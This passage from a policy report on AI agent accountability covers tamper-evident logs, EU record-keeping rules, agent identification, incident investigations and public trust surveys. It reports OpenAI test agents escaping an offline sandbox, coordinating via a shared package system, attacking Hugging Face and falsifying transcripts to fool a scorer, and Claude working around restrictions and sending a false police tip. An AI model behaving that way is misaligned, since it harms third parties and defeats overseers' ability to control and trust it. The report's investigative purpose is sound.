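Changing the first entry changes every later fingerprint. If someone alters the entry but leaves the old fingerprints in place, an auditor who recalculates them will see the mismatch. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

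But the office controls its own log, so it could change the entry and recalculate the whole chain. The new fingerprints, 13, 21 and 92, would match the altered entries. An auditor could detect the change only by knowing that the last fingerprint used to be 43. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, therefore recommends keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint in outside storage that nobody can edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints on a blockchain, but notes that other services could do much the same job. For example, the office could email the latest fingerprint to a regulator every night. It could still rewrite that day's entries before sending the email, so sending fingerprints more often would leave fewer entries open to tampering.

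A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, or an event that nobody recorded. If the agent opens the wrong file and never logs it, the chain will preserve an incomplete history. Zhao distinguishes between integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries, and completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. Suppliers who advertise "tamper-proof" logs are offering integrity at best.

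To check whether an agent's log is complete, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write. If the payment system lists 212 stopped payments and the agent's log lists 209, at least three are missing from the log. The auditor should also look for stops that appear only in the agent's log, since those entries may be false. Database access records could similarly show which files the agent opened. *AUDITA* (2026) criticises an IETF draft with features similar to Sharif's for relying on a single writer. This weakness is especially serious for agents, because OpenAI has reported agents that tried to tamper with their own run records.

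Records can still fail when more parties write them. Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their design fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the participants conspire. Outside systems also cannot confirm an agent's stated reasons, however carefully the office preserves them.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. aai-institute notes in its guide to record-keeping that the Act doesn't specify what most systems must record. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

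Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the firm that supplies a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

Six months is a short time to keep a benefits agent's logs. Robodebt demands could concern payments from more than five years earlier, and some parents in the Dutch scandal waited longer than that for anyone to believe them. An office that deleted its logs after six months would leave many claimants without the best evidence of what went wrong. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably require offices to keep logs for longer, and a sensible minimum would be the time allowed for an appeal plus the time it takes to decide one. A court may count missing logs against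 a firm, but that doesn't help a claimant who needs to know what they contained.

Aviation rules are much more specific. They list dozens of measurements that an airliner's flight data recorder must capture, including altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. A separate recorder captures sound in the cockpit. Both must survive a crash, and accident investigators take charge of them afterwards. Investigators could still read the recorders from Air France Flight 447 after almost two years on the floor of the Atlantic.

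Automated cars have a simpler equivalent. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a device that records when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to show whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the car braked late.

The AI Act covers systems as different as exam graders and border controls, so it could hardly prescribe a list as detailed as the one for airliners. But the rule for automated cars shows that a short list can be useful. Legislators could require every high-risk agent to record who authorised it, what it was allowed to do, and when a person approved or stopped an action. They could also require an outside copy of the log's latest fingerprint, because without one the operator could edit the log undetected before investigators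 arrived.

### How many agents identify themselves?

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents, up to the end of 2025. For 21, they found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Seven agents had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from.

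Monitoring also varied. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and six gave only reasoning summaries. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. A benefits office should ask about this before signing a contract.

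These figures describe what companies documented, since Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. Some companies may keep better records than they advertise. All the companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

More recent evidence suggests that most agents still don't identify themselves. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that from July to September 2026, the agent gave no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions that the security company Arkose Labs considered legitimate. Arkose gathered the data from its own customers' websites and has a commercial interest in the problem, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

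Some companies think agents should be treated the same as their users. Staufer and colleagues cite Perplexity's argument that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a web page for someone. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity's argument is reasonable when the agent only reads a public page, but weaker when the agent buys something or changes an account, because someone may later need to find out whether a person or a machine did it.

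### Privacy, surveillance and cost

A record that traces an action back to a person also reveals things about that person. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. A log of those instructions would reveal far more than an ordinary browsing history. If every service saw the same identifier, they could combine what they knew about the user.

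To limit this, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, encrypting some information so that only a particular auditor can read it, and putting only a fingerprint of a conversation in the transparency log. But even a fingerprint reveals that something happened at a certain time. If the original text is very short, such as "claim refused", an outsider may be able to guess it and check the guess against the fingerprint, unless the office added secret random text before making the fingerprint.

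Deleting an old entry would break a hash chain, which seems to conflict with a person's right to have data erased. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the sensitive content. An operator can then erase the content, such as the claimant's medical details, and still verify the chain and keep the record that the agent made a decision. An operator could abuse this to erase evidence, so the log also records each erasure.

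Caseworkers have reasons to worry too. Records of when they opened and approved each file could prove that they had only 48 seconds to decide, which would help them if a manager blamed them for an error. But managers could also use these records to rank them by speed daily. There is a partial precedent in aviation, where American law bars accident investigators from publishing cockpit voice recordings. A benefits office could likewise reserve detailed logs for appeals, audits and investigations, and prohibit their use in routine performance reviews.

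*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) raises a concern about the concentration of power. A few companies or a government holding records of what everyone's agents did would know a great deal about everyone. It is safer for each organisation to keep the records it made, and for an auditor to see only those relevant to the case, than to store everything in one central database. However, separate records make patterns across organisations harder to find.

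Storing the records will probably cost less than protecting so much sensitive information, connecting the records of several companies, and paying people to investigate. If the benefits agent takes 30,000 steps a day and the office keeps 400 kilobytes of context for each, it will accumulate 12 gigabytes a day, or about 3 terabytes over 250 working days, which is cheap to store. The office could save money by keeping full details only for steps that led to a stopped payment, but it would then know less about people the agent wrongly continued to pay.

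### Agents outside any scheme

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run an agent without an identifier or a log. Criminals have an obvious reason to do this, and they could also steal a legitimate agent's identifier, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, which documents unexpected agent activity on the public internet, includes an apparent case from October 2026 in which agents searched historical newspapers across five archives. It lists both the model and the operator as unknown. Searching old newspapers does little harm, but outsiders would find it just as hard to trace a more harmful action.

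A service can refuse to deal with agents that don't identify themselves. This is fairly easy if only agents use the service. It is harder for a public website, because an agent can pretend to be a person, and strict identity checks would burden people who want to stay anonymous. The case for mandatory identification is strongest where an action has serious consequences and few people need anonymity. For example, the benefits office's payment system could reject any request to stop a payment unless the request included a valid delegation record, whichever model the agent ran on.

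## What can investigators establish after an AI incident?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and left behind an enormous number of records, including their own written reasoning. OpenAI let outside researchers read a large part of these records. The case is the best evidence so far of what investigators can learn from agents' records, and of what they miss when the company under investigation sets the terms of access.

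### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve data known as a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. They also got onto the internet, and within days hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

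According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert the day before. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. Its analysis of its own systems found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A victim can establish that much from its own logs, but it can't read the attackers' reasoning.

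### Six days on site

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

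The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much worse report. At that stage the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that used the message board without attacking anyone could easily have been missing. The investigators also thought PHASEONE, a name that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of some project. They learned on the third visit that it usually meant one agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to others.

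Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged two million, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to finish them. The investigators therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

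GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to read the transcripts, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to check the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues never caught the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They think a competent person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, though nobody could have read so much in six days without AI.

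### What the investigators established

The basic facts seem well established. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To check that the records were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of that size can rule out a large gap in the records, but it could miss a few important agents.

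The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had figured out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI's version of the system made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Early reports said instead that the agents wanted to steal answers, and OpenAI's own account still gives more weight to the search for solutions.

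A chain of thought can be unfaithful, but the evidence here is stronger than in the experiments with exam questions because many agents gave similar reasons, and their messages to one another and later actions matched those reasons. Some agents also recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out more careful ones, which would be harder to spot. Whenever the investigators saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, the agent's aim was to fool the automated scorer. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human staff, which goes beyond this evidence.

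### What they could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the other. All seven are about the agents rather than the company, and they include which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked, as well as the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's internal systems.

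The outside investigation left out much of what a tribunal or a parliament would ask. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation, fixed some weaknesses and restarted its tests. The leaders handling that investigation didn't know about the board or understand its significance. The questions most relevant to accountability are who knew about the board, whom they told and who approved the restart. The public has only OpenAI's answers, which the outside investigators did not check.

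The investigation also didn't cover what in training caused the main model's behavior. OpenAI reports that a training run that contributed to the model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may explain much of what it did. An expert could test this explanation by running the model again with solvable tasks, or with a way to give up, to see whether it still attacked anyone. But the investigators could not query the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out such experiments.

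The investigation also had gaps unrelated to OpenAI's terms. Many of the agents, including important organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators never found out why. They suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. Nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if the agents had kept running.

### Was it independent?

Critics of the report point out that OpenAI set the scope and dates, supplied the data and credits, and could remove any non-public information. OpenAI will also decide whether to invite outsiders next time. Some critics say no other industry would call such an inquiry independent.

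Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. They took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a wider set of data when they complained of gaps. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

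The critics are right about the terms, but the report is still worth much more than a company's account of itself. Its description of the agents is unflattering to OpenAI, and it explains its own limits in enough detail for readers to allow for them. The harder problem is that the next company may be less generous under similar terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement.

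### Incidents that nobody noticed

METR and Redwood were examining an attack that was already known, whereas Anthropic first had to find out whether it had any incidents to investigate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the internet. One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

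Searching on that scale is difficult even with a very good detector. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in a million, Anthropic's staff would have about 481 false alarms to review.

The cause was also different from the one at OpenAI. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company it believes is fictional has done harm, but that doesn't show that it is willing to harm anyone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the point that a bad action doesn't by itself establish a bad motive, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. An investigator who had only the victims' logs might have treated the two companies' incidents as the same.

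In October, Anthropic published a broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agency sites, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

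One case shows why the person or body affected often can't start an investigation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But a more convincing tip might have led detectives to spend weeks on an innocent person without suspecting that a machine had written it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Only Anthropic had the records to connect the tip with Claude, so nobody could have asked the company for an explanation until it checked them.

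Anthropic's searches were much broader than the inquiry at OpenAI, but Anthropic itself ran them, decided what counted as an incident and assessed the harm. A good system would search as broadly and also let outsiders check a sample of what the company had dismissed.

### What Cruise left out

A company can also report an incident promptly but leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

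Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff intended the video to show the dragging, and nobody mentioned it aloud, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging.

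In this case the authorities could impose consequences. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million, and it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, for which it paid a further $500,000.

The omission came to light fairly quickly because anyone who watched the whole video could see it. An official given a summary of 1,300 transcripts can't check it as easily. Quinn Emanuel's inquiry also shows that a company can let outsiders ask who knew what and when. The firm interviewed dozens of Cruise's people about the sort of question that OpenAI's agreement excluded.

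### Duties to report

Three sets of rules now tell AI companies when to report an incident, although only the first is fully in force.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
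| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, to the state | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Firms that supply high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

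The deadlines matter less than the event that triggers them, because a company that is slow to understand its own incident can still meet every deadline. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, one day after it connected its agents with Hugging Face, which would have met any deadline in the table. But if somebody had recognised the late-May activity as reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired about a month before the attack.

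It is also unclear whether SB 53 required a report at all. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive a scoring system during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that meets the definition. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly doesn't.

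The public has almost no evidence about how many reports companies have filed, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company had disclosed far fewer losses of control than it admitted to investigators, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to the total.

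### What a thorough investigation needs

In 2025, before any of these incidents, Carson Ezell and colleagues proposed a way to analyse incidents involving AI agents. They divide the possible causes into three kinds, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have involved all of them:

- System factors come from how the developer built and trained the model, such as training that rewarded cheating.
- Contextual factors come from the situation the agent was in. Here they included impossible tasks, a shared system that could carry messages, and requests from other agents.
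- Cognitive factors are errors in the agent's own reasoning, such as the false belief that the scoring system would read its transcript.

Ezell and colleagues say that to tell which of these mattered, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Much of this is too sensitive to publish, so they recommend that developers and deployers keep it and hand it over when investigators ask. METR and Redwood had good logs, so they could say a lot about context and reasoning, but little about the system because they lacked access to the main model or its training.

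METR had published its own proposals on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Companies would keep a log of incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst. METR had documented 44 such incidents at four companies in a report that May. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposals, investigators should establish how far the misbehaviour went, identify its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an inquiry would go much further than what was done at OpenAI.

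| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
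| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can be useful because it gives the public basic facts sooner. That is a fair defence of the August report, provided somebody eventually does the longer inquiry.

### Should investigators have compulsory powers?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI think Congress should create a federal body to investigate AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records, and the NTSB can compel people to provide documents and testimony. But according to Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, the only people known to have examined the July incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent".

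The strongest reason for compulsory powers is that they would let investigators pursue the questions OpenAI left out. An investigator with a subpoena could read the messages that OpenAI's staff sent in late May. The main model still exists in encrypted form, so an investigator could also demand to run it under tight isolation. Congress has found voluntary methods limited. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), but METR knew only what OpenAI had shown it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive declined to appear.

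Companies reasonably object that the evidence may include training methods that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and that several agencies might investigate the same event at once. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting certain confidential information in law, giving one agency priority, and allowing investigations only after clear triggers and only into the incident itself. The triggers would be hard to define. Unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would be a sensible trigger that would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't cover a false tip that an agent submitted through a public form.

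Investigators also need expertise in these models, which few people outside the large developers have. The NTSB partly solves the same problem by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute specialists to an investigation, while its own staff lead the work and its board decides on the cause. An AI board could use researchers from METR or a rival developer in the same way. Its independence from the White House would be less certain, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably means the president could dismiss its members.

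Aviation is also an imperfect comparison because a plane crash is hard to overlook. A board that investigated only obvious accidents would never have heard of Anthropic's January incident. To find such incidents, it would need the power to inspect companies' incident logs. That power is closer to ordinary regulation, and the companies would resist it more strongly.

Compulsion could also make people less candid, because engineers who expect their words to be used in a lawsuit will choose them carefully. American law reduces this risk in aviation by barring the NTSB's reports, including its conclusions about the cause, from civil suits for damages, though courts can still use its investigators' factual findings. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that suffered a break-in could use such findings to show a court what the developer's staff had seen beforehand, but it would have to prove for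 itself that they had been careless.

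## Has public trust fallen, and does openness restore it?

The evidence is weaker than one might expect for two claims critics often make, that opaque AI systems are destroying public trust and that openness would restore it. Few people will ever read an incident report or an agent's log. Most judge AI by what they have tried, what they hear and whom they believe.

### From low to lower

In 2021 and again in June 2026, the polling organisation Pew asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. In 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about 2:1 in 2021 to more than 5:1 in 2026.

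Some of that increase may come from the wording. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which sound fairly harmless. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so people had a different technology in mind. Still, the change is probably too big for wording alone to explain. Concerned people already outnumbered excited ones in 2021.

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 to see whether negative views of AI depended on how pollsters asked the question. All five used random samples, of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. When Ipsos asked people to rate AI's effect on society on a scale, 17% chose "extremely bad" and 2% chose "extremely good". In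 Britain, Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

However, people can be concerned about AI without distrusting it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Some of the 64% may worry because they think AI works well enough to take their jobs.

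Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, although most expect AI to put their personal information at risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that use is rising, views are souring and trust "remains low". Trust in AI has probably fallen in the United States if it means a favourable opinion, but it may well have risen if it means willingness to rely on the technology.

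A much larger study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain this. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped to fund the work. Of those surveyed, 54% were wary of trusting AI, but 72% accepted its use. People had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society. Wariness did not necessarily make people careful, since two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

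### Systems, companies and governments

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* suggests a reason. In its survey of 30 countries, those where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be the ones where most people expected it to help their economy.

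Trust in companies that use AI has been steadier than American attitudes to AI would suggest. In that 30-country survey, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. In the 2026 survey, which covered 32 countries, the average was 47%. The comparison is rough because the list of countries changed, but there is no sign of a collapse. In Britain, the 2026 figure was 37%.

Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the international average at 54%, with Singapore at 81% and the United States lowest at 31%. Labow found that 39% of Americans trust neither main party to handle AI well. Commercial pollster Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, and the federal government scored lower. Only respondents themselves,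 their families and their friends had positive scores.

Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting it to use AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) surveyed people across OECD member countries on how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. About 43% were confident that agencies would suit services better to individual needs, and 42% that they would lower costs. Fewer were confident that agencies would treat people fairly (35%), be open about where they use AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%). Over a third (35%) were not confident of any of the six outcomes.

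Those figures are a baseline, because the OECD first asked the question in 2025. They also don't follow general trust in government across countries. More than 40% of people in the United Kingdom and in Estonia, whose digital services other governments often study, had no confidence in any of the outcomes. Opinion was less hostile in an earlier OECD survey about social benefits, where 40% thought that using AI to help process and approve applications was good for users and 25% thought it was not.

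### Is opacity to blame?

These surveys cannot show that opacity caused distrust, because none compared people's views of the same system when it was open and when it was closed. People have many other reasons to dislike AI, including lost jobs, electricity use and fake videos.

The differences between groups suggest that some of these reasons matter more than others. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. A chatbot is no harder for Democrats to understand than for Republicans, and it is probably not much more opaque in the United States than in Singapore. Opacity could still lower trust everywhere, but it can't explain why trust differs so much among people who face the same technology.

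An OECD finding seems more favourable to the idea that openness restores trust. About three in ten people who could explain AI to someone else were very positive about government use of it, compared with about one in ten of those unfamiliar with the term. Understanding may build trust, but the gap could also arise because enthusiasts tend to learn more about AI, or because the people who knew more about it were younger and better educated. Knowing what AI is also doesn't tell anyone why an AI agent stopped a particular benefit payment.

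### After the scandals

National polls are a poor way to detect whether badly run automated systems permanently destroy trust in government, even in the Netherlands and Australia, the obvious places to look. Robodebt unlawfully claimed money from roughly 2% of Australian adults, and the accused Dutch parents were about 0.2% of adults in their country. Even if all these people had trusted their government before and never did again, the national figure would fall by about two percentage points in Australia and hardly at all in the Netherlands. For comparison, AP-NORC's poll has a margin of error of nearly three points.

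A visible fall in trust would therefore have to come mainly from people who only heard about the scandals. But the Dutch cabinet resigned in the middle of the pandemic, and Australia changed government before the royal commission reported on Robodebt. A simple comparison of trust before and after would mix the effects of the scandals with those of the pandemic and the change of government.

An OECD review of 200 government uses of AI provides indirect evidence. It identified public resistance as a possible obstacle in almost half the cases it examined, and attributed some of that resistance to earlier failures of automated decision-making. These are judgements about projects, and the review did not measure how many people stopped trusting the state. A lasting loss of trust among the victims of these failures seems very likely, but a lasting national loss is much harder to demonstrate. Researchers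 could measure the effect on victims by following the accused Dutch parents for several years and comparing them with similar parents whom the tax authority left alone.

### Explaining a government decision

Experiments are better suited to questions about cause, because researchers can show similar people the same decision with different amounts of information.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of openness. Access means the algorithm is available for inspection, and explanation means people learn how it reached a result. Participants considered either a refused visa, where the rules leave officials little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where officials have more. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of this effect extended to trust in the human official. But the results were not consistent across the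 two scenarios, so an office can't assume that what works for visas will work for benefits.

Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the study and again found that explanation raised trust. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that access mattered too. FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants received an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Every type of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions on how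 participants could get the result they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the work, describes the effect of these instructions as "limited but real".

Both studies measured what people thought of a system, and the system itself did not improve. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may appreciate a government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, explanations would be as useful to an agency with a bad system as to an honest agency with a good one.

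### When disclosure costs trust

Disclosing that AI was involved often reduces trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined whether people trust someone less after learning from them that they used AI. The tasks ranged from communications and data analysis to art, and the people disclosing their AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, all preregistered, meaning that they published their plans beforehand.

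Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, apparently because people saw its use as less legitimate. Trust fell with different phrasings of the disclosure, and whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. They report that trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

According to an account of the research from the University of Arizona, people lose even more trust when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user discloses it. Suppose public trust in a benefits office falls by 10 points if it admits to using an AI agent and by 25 if it is found out. Staying silent then preserves more trust, on average, only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. A government office should probably expect to be found out, since journalists, auditors or unhappy employees could expose it.

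Other experiments measured how readers react when they learn that AI helped write the news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes one with only 40 participants, who read articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detailed disclosures. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* mentions a similar conflict. In one survey, 94% of news readers wanted to know when journalists use AI, although people believe AI-written news less.

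People can reasonably want information that lowers their trust, just as someone buying a used car wants to know if it has been in an accident. Participants in the news experiment also checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure, which is a sensible response to learning that a machine wrote part of an article.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in what people knew beforehand explain much of the conflict. Participants in the government experiments already knew that an algorithm was involved, so an explanation could only add detail. Schilke and Reimann's participants often learned only from the disclosure that AI was involved, and many found this unwelcome.

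This suggests that disclosure should do less harm where people already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which people who read research abstracts without a disclosure speculated about who had written them. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. But Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when people already knew about the AI. Perhaps readers of an abstract mainly want to know what they are reading, while someone judging a professor also cares whether the professor did the work.

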